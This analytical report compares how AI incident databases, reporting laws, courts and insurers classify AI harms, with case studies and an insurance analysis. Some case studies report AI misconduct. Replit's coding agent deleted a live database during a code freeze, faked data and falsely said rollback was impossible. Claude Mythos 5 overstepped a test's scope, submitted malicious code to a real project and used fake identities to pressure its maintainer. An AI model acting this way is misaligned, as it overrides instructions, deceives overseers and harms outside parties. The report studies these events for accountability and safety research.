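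In September, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that thousands of commercial general liability policies carried the exclusion. That is plausible, but a count of filings cannot confirm it. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO endorsements at Verisk, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Two days after the first article, *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) described a split market with no clear standard. These accounts can all be true because thousands of policies are a small part of the US commercial market.

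Insurers are also choosing different exclusions. Big "I" found that some exclude AI from all general liability cover, while others exclude it only from cover for personal and advertising injury. McMullin expects some form of AI exclusion to spread quickly to most lines of insurance, but thinks competition could hold some insurers back. A company that uses AI throughout its business has little reason to buy a policy that excludes most of what it does.

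Lam defends exclusions on the grounds that underwriters who could not remove an unfamiliar risk might refuse to insure the business at all. That is a good reason to offer a narrow exclusion as an option, but a weaker reason for a broad one, which may leave the business with a policy that looks comprehensive but fails when needed. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Brokers have an interest in cover they can sell, but the wording of CG 40 48 supports the concern. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, also expects coverage disputes over the new exclusions.

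### When sixty injuries are one loss

If no exclusion applies to a claim, the insurer must decide whether to combine it with others. *Aggregation* clauses determine which losses count together for deductibles (the part the policyholder pays first) and limits (the most the insurer will pay).

Suppose sixty patients receive the same wrong dose. The pharmacy's policy has a deductible of $25,000 per occurrence, a limit of $1 million per occurrence and an overall annual limit of $2 million. Leaving aside legal costs, the insurer would pay:

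| | Each patient's loss is $20,000 | Each patient's loss is $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All sixty are one occurrence | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each is a separate occurrence | Nothing | $1.5 million |

The pharmacy wants the smaller losses counted as one occurrence, because otherwise every claim falls below the deductible, but it wants the larger losses counted as sixty, because a single occurrence would reach the $1 million limit. Each side's preferred count depends on how much the policy would pay, not on how many people the chatbot hurt.

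US judges usually count occurrences by looking for the cause of the losses. If one faulty update led to all sixty wrong answers, the insurer could call the update the cause. The pharmacy could reply that each patient had a separate conversation with the chatbot. Both descriptions are accurate, and the policy may not specify which to use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* advises insurers to consider stating in their aggregation clauses what makes separate losses count as one. For example, a clause might combine all losses from the same model version, or only those from the same defect.

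Claims-made policies often treat related claims as if they were all made on the date of the first. If one patient complained in December 2026 and the other fifty-nine in 2027, all sixty claims might fall under the 2026 policy. That would help the pharmacy if its 2027 policy excluded AI, but hurt it if the 2026 policy had a low limit.

Insurers also worry about losses that hit many customers at once. Insurance works best when losses are independent, so that premiums from the many customers without a claim pay for the few who have one. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three providers account for more than 80 per cent of deployments of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. A defect in a popular model could therefore cause losses for thousands of customers at the same time. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has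 argued that insurers could absorb one very large AI loss but would struggle to price a model provider's mistake that affects many businesses.

Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers AI losses accumulated across many insured businesses. The options they consider include a shared reinsurance pool, bonds that transfer the risk to investors, and government support. Bonds would need an objective trigger, such as an outage of a certain length, but a long outage might cause little insured loss and a subtle error might cause a lot. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers exclude failures of upstream model providers for now. Under that exclusion, two businesses could suffer the same loss from the same wrong answer, but only a business whose own staff had introduced the fault would be covered.

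### Policies written for AI

A small group of insurers sells *affirmative* cover, which covers AI risks by name. The oldest product in the study by Leung and colleagues is Munich Re's aiSure, available since 2018, which backs the performance guarantees that AI sellers give their customers. If a seller guarantees that its fraud detector will catch 95 per cent of fraudulent payments and it catches only 90 per cent, the seller owes the customer compensation and Munich Re covers that cost.

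A performance guarantee pays out when the system's measured performance falls short of the guaranteed level. The customer does not have to show that anyone was careless or that an accident happened. Such a policy could pay for a gradual decline in accuracy that no newspaper reported and no court would consider. It could pay nothing for a serious injury if the system stayed within its guaranteed error rate.

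Other insurers offer AI liability cover, which works more like an ordinary liability policy. Armilla began selling it in April 2025 with backing from Lloyd's insurers, and raised its maximum cover to $25 million in January 2026. AIUC offers up to $50 million and ties its policies to an audit against its own standard for AI agents. HSB, part of Munich Re, introduced a policy for small businesses in March 2026. Coalition, a cyber insurer, has a narrower endorsement that pays for responding to deepfakes.

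No insurer has published the claims history that outsiders would need to judge how well its affirmative product pays. Rosanes also reports that no *admitted* product replaces the cover that the generative AI exclusions remove. An admitted insurer is licensed by the state and generally files its policy forms with it. Businesses can buy cover from non-admitted insurers, but if one fails, state guarantee funds usually do not pay its policyholders' claims.

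### A map of 1,430 cells

Leung and colleagues built a matrix to compare these products with older policies and exclusions. It crosses 55 AI threats, such as hallucination (confident invention by a model) and deepfake fraud, with 26 insurance items. Each of the 1,430 cells has one of four codes:

| Code | Meaning | Cells | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | Public materials name the threat or use wording that captures it | 243 | 17.0% |
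| Silent | The policy neither clearly covers nor excludes it | 127 | 8.9% |
| Excluded | The policy or endorsement removes it | 91 | 6.4% |
| No position | The product is unrelated, or there is too little evidence | 969 | 67.8% |

Three people coded every cell independently, using the same evidence and rules. They used language models to find sources and check for consistency, but not to decide codes. They discussed disagreements and, when they could not settle one, chose the more cautious code, such as "silent" instead of "affirmative".

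The coders' rules affect the totals considerably. If an insurer's web page names hallucination as a covered risk, the coders mark that cell affirmative without seeing the contract, so an exclusion in the contract would not change the code. Leung and colleagues did not examine signed policies or paid claims. They warn that the matrix measures what insurers publicly claim, and that their count of affirmative cells is an upper bound.

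The coders were stricter with the ISO endorsements, marking as excluded only the three threats that the published wording directly captures. They acknowledge that a broad reading of "arising out of" could exclude many more. Berkley's PC 51380 has 39 excluded cells, so a company comparing the two counts could easily underestimate the ISO exclusion.

Of the 461 cells with any position, 52.7 per cent are affirmative. This percentage doesn't measure how much AI risk businesses have insured, because 14 of the 26 items are products chosen for offering AI cover, and a start-up's new policy gets one column, the same as the entire standard cyber market. The matrix includes general liability only through its exclusions, so it also omits much of the silent cover in ordinary business policies. It is more useful for looking up a particular threat than for estimating the size of the market.

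A follow-up study, which Leung and colleagues cite, matched the 55 threats to 3,054 public incidents from 2024 to 2026. Model drift, in which a system's accuracy declines as the world changes, had seven affirmative cells and no recorded incidents. Deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat, had only three affirmative cells. Insurers may be covering the wrong things, but drift also causes slow losses that a customer would measure privately and journalists would rarely notice.

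### Whether deliberate design can be an accident

The most important recent ruling on this kind of cover is *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC*. On 27 February 2026, Judge Sheldon Rennie of the Delaware Superior Court decided that Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against lawsuits over harm to children. Individuals had filed about 3,400 complaints, school districts and local governments had filed about 1,700, and 43 states had also sued. They alleged that Meta designed Facebook and Instagram to keep children engaged, partly by using algorithms to choose what they saw, and that the results included addiction, depression and self-harm.

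The policies required the insurers to defend suits over bodily injury caused by an "occurrence". Both sides agreed that this meant an accident and that California law applied. To avoid defending Meta, the insurers had to show that the complaints could not possibly fall within the policies. Meta argued that it had not intended to hurt anyone and that the plaintiffs had accused it of negligence, which liability insurance normally covers.

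Rennie applied a two-step test, first asking whether the complaints alleged anything other than strictly deliberate conduct. He relied on the facts alleged rather than the word "negligence", and those facts were that Meta had chosen its features to maximise engagement. Under the California decisions he followed, an act can be deliberate even if the person did not mean to cause harm. In one of them, a landowner had hired contractors to cut down trees that turned out to belong to a neighbour. Her mistake about the boundary did not make the felling an accident, though a contractor dropping a chainsaw might have been one.

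Meta also pointed to claims that it had failed to warn users. Rennie treated these as claims about misleading statements, which do not count as accidents under California law, and found them closely tied to Meta's deliberate design. But he added in a footnote that a failure to warn might in principle be a separate basis for negligence, and that Meta had not clearly distinguished the two. A future defendant could try that argument.

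The second step was to ask whether something unexpected and independent had intervened between the deliberate act and the harm. Meta argued that other people's posts had done so. It relied on *Ledesma*, a 2018 California Supreme Court case in which an employer was accused of carelessly hiring a man who then sexually assaulted a child. The court held that the assault could be an accident from the employer's point of view. Rennie thought Meta's position was closer to that of an opioid distributor whose marketing had predictably led to addiction. According to the complaints, Meta had built its platforms to deliver other people's content, so harmful content did not appear there by chance.

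About a month later, a California jury reached a verdict that seems to contradict Rennie's ruling. Salimbene and Fliegel (2026) report in *Insurance Coverage Fallout in the Wake of Social Media Addiction Ruling* that the jury held Meta and YouTube liable for millions of dollars over allegedly addictive design. The verdict against Meta was for negligence, and Meta asked Rennie to reconsider. He refused in the Delaware Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC's Motion for Reargument* (2026). He wrote that a company can be negligent without causing an "accident", and that the jury had judged the evidence, whereas the insurers' duty to defend Meta depended on the allegations and what the insurers knew when Meta first asked them to pay. Two courts can therefore classify the same design decisions differently, one as negligent and the other as deliberate,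 without either being mistaken.

Lawyers for policyholders have criticised the ruling. *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend* (Malone and O'Neill, 2026) calls it "potentially troubling". Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* points out that it reflects only one court's view of California law. An obvious objection is that companies design almost every product deliberately. If deliberate design alone ruled out an accident, general liability insurance would be of little use against defective-design claims, which manufacturers buy it to cover.

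The second step of Rennie's test answers part of this objection. A manufacturer may choose a brake part deliberately and still be surprised when it breaks. Meta cited a 1959 California decision that treated a product's defect as unforeseen even though the product was sold on purpose. It is hard to decide how much a company must foresee. Rennie relied on a case about a contractor who laid flooring knowing that moisture might damage it, but underestimated the danger. The damage was not an accident because the contractor knew of the risk.

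That reasoning could matter a lot for AI, because developers know that their models make mistakes. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot confuses two tablet strengths. The pharmacy could call this an unexpected malfunction, but its insurer might reply that everyone knows chatbots invent things and that the pharmacy took the risk deliberately. If the chatbot had learned to flatter patients because the pharmacy rewarded it for high ratings, the insurer's argument would be closer to the one that succeeded against Meta. Whether the harm came from a lack of ability or an alignment failure might then affect whether the patient could collect from the insurer, even though her negligence claim could ignore that distinction.

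Policy terms might give claimants a reason to describe the facts differently. An allegation that a developer knowingly trained its chatbot to be addictive could impress a jury and support punitive damages, but it could also lead the insurer to deny coverage, leaving the developer without the money to pay a settlement. A claimant suing a small company may do better to allege that an employee released an untested update by mistake.

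### Meta's appeal and the cases to come

Rennie ruled only on the insurers' duty to defend Meta. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026), the ruling does not settle whether they must also indemnify Meta. Deciding that could require evidence about what Meta did. In May he entered a partial final judgment so that Meta could appeal before the court dealt with a remaining claim by the insurer Chubb to recover defence costs it had already paid.

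Meta appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court on 11 June, and the appeal appears to be undecided. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026) reports that the underlying lawsuits could eventually cost Meta and other social media companies up to $400 billion. A California court might also read California law differently. Law360's *Google's Calif. Forum Win Sets Stage For MDL Coverage Fight* describes a separate Delaware decision that lets Google argue for its own social media cover in California rather than before Rennie.

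No court seems to have decided yet whether a policy covers injuries caused by a chatbot or an AI agent. McMullin told Insurance Journal that there was no leading case on the new AI exclusions, and she expects early disputes over directors' and errors-and-omissions policies. *How CGL Policies May Respond To Novel AI Psychosis Claims*, an article from the law firm Wiley, predicts disputes across all kinds of insurance over suits alleging that chatbots contributed to mental illness or death. Many of the first claims will probably concern older policies without AI exclusions, so judges may have to decide what counts as an accident before they decide what "arising out of" generative AI means.

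## The same events followed through every system

Real events are harder to classify than an invented overdose, because people dispute the facts and some of the records contain mistakes. Five events have left enough documents to follow:

- In April 2025 Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued its developer in *Raine v. OpenAI*.
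- In early 2024 an employee of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues.
- In April 2026 the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a court motion with errors that included AI hallucinations.
- In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database.
- In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project.

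In the table, "recorded" means that a record of the event exists. "Meets", "fails" and "undecided" come from applying the published rules to the known facts, and no regulator, judge or insurer has adopted them. For the reporting laws, the event is assumed to have happened in December 2026 somewhere the law applies. Businesses rarely publish their insurance claims, so the last column is based on typical policy wordings.

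| Event | AIID | AIM | AI reporting laws | Civil law | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | Recorded: incident 1192 | Recorded: three entries | Undecided in the EU; fails in California | Recorded: wrongful death suit | Undecided: accident or deliberate design |
| Arup | Recorded: incident 634 | Recorded: three entries | Fails: no high-risk system or listed harm | Meets: misrepresentation by the fraudsters | Undecided: depends on the crime policy |
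| Sullivan & Cromwell | Recorded: incident 1558 | Undecided: unclear which harm applies | Fails: no listed harm | Undecided: depends on the judge and on clients' losses | Undecided: needs a client's claim |
| Replit | Recorded: incident 1152 | Recorded: one entry | Fails: no high-risk system or listed harm | Undecided: depends on the contract | Fails under general liability; undecided under other lines |
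| AISI test | Recorded: incident 1633 | Meets the definition of a hazard | Fails: no listed harm | Fails: no loss to compensate | Fails: no insured loss |

The AIID includes all five events, partly because an event missing from every database would have been hard to choose. The reporting laws agree almost completely. Only a death like Raine's might require a company to file a report.

### The death of Adam Raine

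The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1192* (2025) is a single record of Raine's death, dated 11 April 2025, the day he died. According to an editor's note, he had reportedly begun using ChatGPT in late 2024 and discussing suicidal thoughts with it in January. His parents sued on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT advised him on how to kill himself, helped him write a note and kept him from turning to family and friends (Fortune, 2025). The database added the lawsuit and a statement from OpenAI to the same record.

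The OECD's monitor has at least three entries for the same death. *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025) appeared when the parents sued. *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025) followed in November, after OpenAI had answered the suit. *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026) appeared the next April, when the teen's mother was campaigning for a law on chatbots. The monitor's search for similar entries evidently failed to match the later two to the first. Since nobody else had died, the later two are duplicates rather than the result of a different way of counting.

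AIM can also combine several events into one entry. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT-Linked Suicides and Psychological Harm* (2025) covers seven lawsuits alleging four suicides and other harms. A count of AIM entries would therefore include Raine's death three times and those four deaths only once.

The first and third entries list both physical harm (death) and psychological harm, while the second lists only death. A language model takes these labels from the articles, which had changed between August and November even though the facts had not. The November entry attributes the death to the use of ChatGPT and its outputs, whereas the April entry suggests a "malfunction or design failure".

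In the November entry, a single story seems to have counted several times toward AIM's label. Four regional Japanese newspapers ran what looks like the same story, under nearly identical headlines, and the model labelled each copy an incident. It labelled another Japanese report of the same denial "complementary information", because OpenAI disputed the chatbot's role. The entry also includes an article about retailers' holiday advertising.

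On the AIID record, the MIT classifier labels the case "overreliance and unsafe use", with AI as the main cause and the outcome as unintentional. The parents' lawyers instead accuse OpenAI of wrongful death, design defects and failure to warn, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, a repost of a news report. A wrongful death claim lets relatives recover damages for a death that someone else wrongly caused. IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine* adds that the family blames "deliberate design choices".

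*ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology* (Booth, 2025) reports that OpenAI said Raine had misused ChatGPT and denied that ChatGPT caused his death. In the court document, as quoted by Radio Royal, OpenAI blames his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". OpenAI's examples include using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and bypassing its safety measures.

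In its answer, OpenAI uses "misuse" more broadly than incident databases do. An incident coder who read only that answer might file the death under malicious use, next to deepfake fraud. That would be a mistake even if OpenAI won the case, because a defendant can apply the word to anything a customer was not supposed to do.

The labels "unintentional" and "deliberate design choices" can both be correct, because OpenAI may have chosen a feature on purpose without intending anyone to die. If OpenAI had a general liability policy with typical terms, a death would count as bodily injury, but the policy would also require an accident. Under the reasoning in the ruling on Meta's insurers, harm that follows predictably from a deliberate design is not an accident. A *Wall Street Journal* report attached to the record in the AI Incident Database describes an amended complaint, which alleges that OpenAI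 twice loosened ChatGPT's rules for discussing suicide in the year before Raine died. That allegation may help the family prove fault, but it also describes a deliberate decision. The claim that OpenAI failed to warn users might fit within a policy more easily, though the Delaware judge left that question open.

The death came before the EU and California reporting duties took effect. If a similar death happened in the EU today, OpenAI might have to report it under Article 55, provided the model counted as having systemic risk and the company accepted that the model had contributed at least indirectly. Deciding whether to report would be awkward for a company that denies causation in court. In California, one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe, and nobody alleges that OpenAI lost control of the model.

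AIM's extra entries result from how it decides what counts as one event. Most of the other disagreement is over cause. The same death is classified as overreliance, a malfunction, a design defect, a customer's misuse and possibly a deliberate choice. The classifications differ much less on the harm. Both databases recorded a death, the lawsuit seeks compensation for one, and an insurer would classify it as bodily injury.

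### The Arup transfer

The fraud began with an email that appeared to come from Arup's chief financial officer in the UK. SC Magazine's *Deepfake video conference convinces employee to send $25M to scammers* (2024) reports that the Hong Kong employee suspected phishing, but changed his mind after a video conference with convincing deepfakes of the finance chief and other colleagues. He then sent 200 million Hong Kong dollars ($25.6 million) in 15 transactions, according to Fortune (2024).

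His change of mind is unusually good evidence that the case meets the AIID's but-for test. The email alone had not persuaded him, so he probably would not have sent the money without the deepfakes. In many frauds, investigators have to guess whether an ordinary lie would have worked as well.

The AI Incident Database has one record for the fraud, with 30 reports attached. Its editors try to attach even articles that mention the case only briefly, and they note that journalists have made it a shorthand for the dangers of deepfakes. The number of reports therefore reflects how famous the case is, and using it to estimate severity or strength of evidence would overrate the case. The transfers took place before the record's date, 2 February 2024, which seems to be the day Hong Kong police described the fraud at a press conference.

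AIM again has at least three entries. The OECD's *AI Deepfake CFO Scam Nets HK$200 Million* (2024) summarises the fraud correctly and labels it as economic harm to a business. However, its explanation of why the event counts as an incident describes non-consensual images, extortion and cyberstalking, which have nothing to do with Arup. The model's label is defensible, so researchers who check only the labels would miss the faulty explanation.

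The OECD's *AI Deepfakes Cause Financial Fraud, Misinformation, and Exploitation Globally* (2024) combines the Arup loss with election misinformation and nonconsensual explicit images. The OECD's *Deepfake video call leads to $25M fraud* (2024) takes its title from the Arup case but consists mostly of general articles about deepfakes. Three Italian outlets in that entry published what appears to be the same piece by Pictet, an asset manager, about investing in deepfake detectors. The model labelled one copy "complementary information" and the other two "hazard". All three Arup entries predate AIM's current procedure, although the OECD has been relabelling its older data.

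In the AI Incident Database, the MIT classifier labeled the risk domain "malicious actors and misuse", the intent "intentional" and the main cause "AI". These labels are hard to reconcile because the fraudsters had the intention, so "human" would have been a more natural choice for the cause. The classifier is supposed to choose the entity that the reports present as the main cause, and an article about deepfakes may well focus on the technology. Even so, the "AI" label looks more like an error than a useful difference of perspective. MIT warns that its classifier works from reports of uneven quality and that some of its labels will not match an expert consensus.

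Arup would have a strong claim for misrepresentation against the fraudsters if it could find them. A claim against whoever made the deepfake software would be much harder, partly because the software worked as designed. The EU's new product liability rules would not help Arup because it is a company. The fraud also falls outside the AI reporting laws, because deepfake software of this kind is not a high-risk system under the AI Act and nobody was injured.

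General liability insurance would not pay, because Arup lost its own money. A crime insurer might question whether the deepfake caused the loss "directly", because an authorised employee made the transfers.

How the insurer counts the 15 transactions could matter as much as the cause of the loss. Suppose a crime policy pays up to $5 million per loss and has no overall limit. If the whole fraud is one loss, the policy pays $5 million. If each transfer is a separate loss, averaging about $1.7 million, the policy could pay the full $25.6 million as long as no transfer exceeded the limit. The AIID might also count the fraud as a single event, but only the insurer's decision to do so would cost Arup about $20 million.

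Most of the disagreement over Arup is therefore about the boundaries between categories. Editors, police, a court and an insurer would all accept that fraudsters deliberately used AI to steal money, so this is the easiest of the five events to name.

### Sullivan & Cromwell's court filing

Nobody disputes the main facts, because Sullivan & Cromwell admitted them. On 9 April 2026 the firm filed an emergency motion in the US bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that on 18 April a partner, Andrew Dietderich, wrote to Chief Judge Martin Glenn to apologise for inaccurate citations and other errors. In the letter, quoted by the legal news site Above the Law (2026), he explained that hallucinations occur when AI tools "fabricate case citations, misquote authorities, or generate non-existent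 legal sources". Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* reports that the firm attached a schedule of the mistakes, reviewed its other filings in the case and found no more errors that it attributed to AI.

The AI Incident Database dates *Incident 1558* by the motion, not the letter. It lists the court, the opposing law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, court-appointed liquidators and the parties to the case among those harmed. The harm was presumably wasted work and damage to the proceedings, because the record includes no injury or specific financial loss. Atherton and McGregor use this filing as an example of how to date and title an incident. They advise editors to state an admitted event directly, but the live record's title still contains "reportedly".

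It is less clear whether the OECD's definition covers the filing. The errors did not injure anyone or disrupt critical infrastructure. A coder could argue that the opposing firm's wasted hours were an economic loss, or that false citations damage the legal system a community depends on. Another coder could call the filing a hazard, since a judge might have relied on an invented case. Both readings are possible because the definition lists kinds of harm but sets no minimum for most of them.

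The filing also mixes causes, because the firm attributed only some of the errors to AI. According to the AIID, the firm acknowledged breaching its own policies on AI use and citation checking. An engineer would probably classify the event as hallucination, while a manager might call it a failure of review. The AI tool invented material and the lawyers did not catch it, and avoiding either failure would have kept that material out of court.

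US judges care more about the lawyers' responsibility than about the tool. They can sanction lawyers for false citations without proof of financial loss and without knowing which AI product invented them. A client who sued for malpractice would have to show harm, such as extra legal fees or a motion that failed because of the errors. The EU and California reporting laws would not apply, since a badly researched motion causes none of the harms they list.

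Leung and colleagues point out that an insurer may see an invented citation as professional negligence. Lawyers' professional liability policies usually respond when a client makes a claim, and many exclude fines and sanctions. A firm that reduced its bill to keep a client happy might never make a claim. The error could then have a public incident record and a letter on a court docket, but no insurance record.

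The systems differ mainly in whether they include this event. The AIID has a low threshold for harm, a malpractice suit requires a loss, and an insurer usually waits for a claim. The databases and the court would have little reason to disagree about what happened, who filed the motion or when.

### Replit's deleted database

Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's social media posts, reports that this happened during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent changes. The deleted data covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

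The two databases start from nearly the same account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* is dated 18 July 2025, and the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) is dated 19 July. Both entries list the event as an incident and record that the agent ignored repeated or explicit instructions and produced fake data.

AIM describes the loss as permanent, but the AIID reports that the agent wrongly claimed a rollback (restoring an earlier version of the data) was impossible, which delayed recovery. If Lemkin recovered the data, AIM's account is wrong, probably because it relied on early reports that may have repeated the agent's claim. A temporary outage and a permanent loss could receive different severity scores and very different insurance payments.

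The MIT classifier labelled the cause "lack of capability or robustness" and the outcome unintentional. But AIM's summary says the agent fabricated data "to cover up the error", which implies a motive. AIM also mentions "misuse", although Lemkin had told the agent not to make changes and nobody seems to have used it to cause harm.

Press reports cannot show which description of the cause is right. If the agent lost track of the freeze during a long task, lack of capability is a fair label. If it processed the instruction correctly but deleted the data anyway to finish its task, its behaviour would fit the definition of an alignment failure. The cause of the fake data is also unclear. A model may fill gaps with plausible text because that is how it generates text, or because training has rewarded it for appearing successful. To distinguish these explanations, an investigator would need the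 agent's full log and probably repeated tests under similar conditions.

AIM labels the harm "economic/property" and "reputational". The word "property" is misleading about insurance coverage, because a standard US general liability policy does not count electronic data as property and so would not cover the deletion. If Replit had a technology errors and omissions policy, that policy might cover a demand from SaaStr for compensation.

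Lemkin had given the agent access to the database but had forbidden it to change anything. Because the agent was allowed in, SaaStr's own cyber policy might not pay unless it covers system failures as well as unauthorised access.

A lawsuit would probably depend on Replit's contract with SaaStr, including any limits on Replit's liability. The EU's product liability rules would not help SaaStr, just as they would not help Arup. The reporting laws would not apply either, because a coding agent is not a high-risk system under the AI Act and California's deception provision does not cover an agent that misleads a customer.

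There is little dispute about whether to include the Replit event or where it begins and ends, but the systems differ on its cause and what to call the harm. "Property" is the clearest example in the five cases of one word with two meanings.

### The AI Security Institute's test

UK AISI was testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. Its *Incident Report* explains that the Institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions that targeted real people and organisations. The Institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the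 code.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts the same event by model and reports that nine of the 43 runs using Mythos 5 were affected. It says the actions "impacted real people and organizations", while the Institute found no evidence of real-world harm. These accounts are compatible, because the Institute also acknowledges that some actions had a limited effect outside the test. The maintainer had to deal with a deceptive request, and GitHub, which hosted the project, had to help remove what the agents had left behind. Whether these effects count as harm depends on where a system sets its threshold.

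The AI Incident Database records all 19 actions as one incident, *Incident 1633*, which matches the Institute's view that they were a few connected behaviours and not separate incidents. The record appears to contradict itself, because it includes a statement that investigators identified no harm but lists software developers, project maintainers and GitHub users as people whom the system "harmed". This is probably because editors fill in a field for people who were "harmed or nearly harmed", as Atherton and McGregor define it, but the public page displays only "which harmed". A researcher who downloaded that field and assumed that everyone in it was harmed would count near misses as injuries.

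The AIID normally excludes errors that stay inside a test. This event qualifies because the agents acted on people outside the test, and a maintainer outside the system stopped the worst attempt. If the maintainer had been simulated, the same behaviour would have been only a test result. The event best fits the OECD's definition of a hazard, because it could plausibly have led to harm. A coder could call it an incident by counting the limited effects on GitHub and its users as harm, but the Institute's findings make that harder to defend.

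The Institute and its researchers offer a clearer cause for this event than is available for any of the other four. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) calls it "a serious incident" despite the lack of harm, and investigates how failures of alignment contributed. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues ran simulated versions of the original test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people, which makes it harder to attribute the attacks to a simple misunderstanding. The paper reports similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

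The Institute's test setup also contributed. In some runs, an incorrect prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. But in other runs, the agent took unauthorised actions even though it had the instructions it needed. The Institute had not told the agent to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. A coder who had to choose a single cause could defend alignment, test design or weak security. These explanations are compatible, since either a safer test or a better-aligned model might have prevented the incident.

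Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) separates this event from three others the company had reported in July, in which Claude models also gained unauthorised access to real systems. In those cases the models could reach the internet because another company's test environment was misconfigured, whereas the Institute had allowed internet access on purpose. A database could reasonably group all four as tests that affected real systems. Someone studying how to contain AI agents would want to classify the Institute's incident separately, because fixing the misconfiguration would not have prevented it.

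California's deception provision covers an agent that deceives its own developer, but Mythos 5 used fake identities to deceive a stranger. The California and EU rules otherwise require serious harm, which the Institute did not find. The maintainer could not easily sue for misrepresentation, because they refused the code and so did not rely on the lies. A negligence claim would need damage, and a liability insurer would have no claim to pay.

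If the maintainer had accepted the code and it had damaged users' systems, AIM would count the event as an incident, the users might have grounds to sue, and cyber policies might cover their recovery costs. Mythos 5 would have behaved the same way up to the maintainer's decision. The disagreement over this event is therefore about whether to include it, which depends largely on that decision.

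## How the mismatch distorts estimates of frequency

Adam Raine's death is recorded once in the AIID, three times in AIM and in one lawsuit. Anyone who read all five records would see that they describe the same death. But researchers often work with thousands of records, too many to read one by one, and can easily misread a chart of records per year as showing how much harm occurred.

### Five factors in every count

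The number of records in a database, a court system or an insurer's files is the product of five factors:

records = exposure × harm rate × reporting × eligibility × records per event

*Exposure* is the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. (The insurance term "silent AI exposure" is unrelated.) The *harm rate* is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. *Reporting* is the chance that somebody notices a harmful event and reports it to the system, and *eligibility* is the chance that a reported event meets the system's definition. The number of records per eligible event can be less than one, because many events may share a record.

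Only exposure and the harm rate describe how much harm AI does. They are the same for all systems that cover the same products and places, so if two such systems have different totals, the difference comes from the other three factors:

| Factor | Incident databases | Courts | Insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | A journalist or contributor hears of the event | A victim finds a lawyer and sues | A business notifies its insurer |
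| Eligibility | The event meets the admission rules | The harm fits a cause of action | The loss triggers a policy and no exclusion applies |
| Records per event | Victims may share one record, or one event may have duplicates | Victims may sue alone or together | Losses may count separately or as one |

A rise over time within one system is also hard to interpret, because different causes can produce the same increase. If the number of lawsuits over chatbots doubles in a year, use may have tripled while the harm rate fell by a third. Use and harm may also have stayed the same while a well-publicised verdict prompted twice as many victims to sue. Or victims who would once have joined a class action may have started suing alone.

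Reporting is probably the hardest factor to measure. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel that an event must pass through before a database's editors can consider it. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise that AI was involved, a record must survive, it must reach somebody who reports it, and the database must pick up the report. If half of the events that reached each of these five stages got through it, about 3 per cent of all events would reach an editor.

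Real reporting rates can be about that low. Mengesha and colleagues cite research based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, which found that about 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a US organisation that handles consumer complaints. If that share rose to 9.6 per cent and the number of frauds stayed the same, complaints would double. Companies' own reports add little. Of the 1,901 incidents that *Whose Risks Count?* matched to companies' US securities filings, the companies had reported fewer than 2 per cent.

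*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that harms that build up slowly, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a distinct event that anyone could report. Such harms may hardly appear in incident data, so a low count is poor evidence that they are rare.

### One faulty update, three counts

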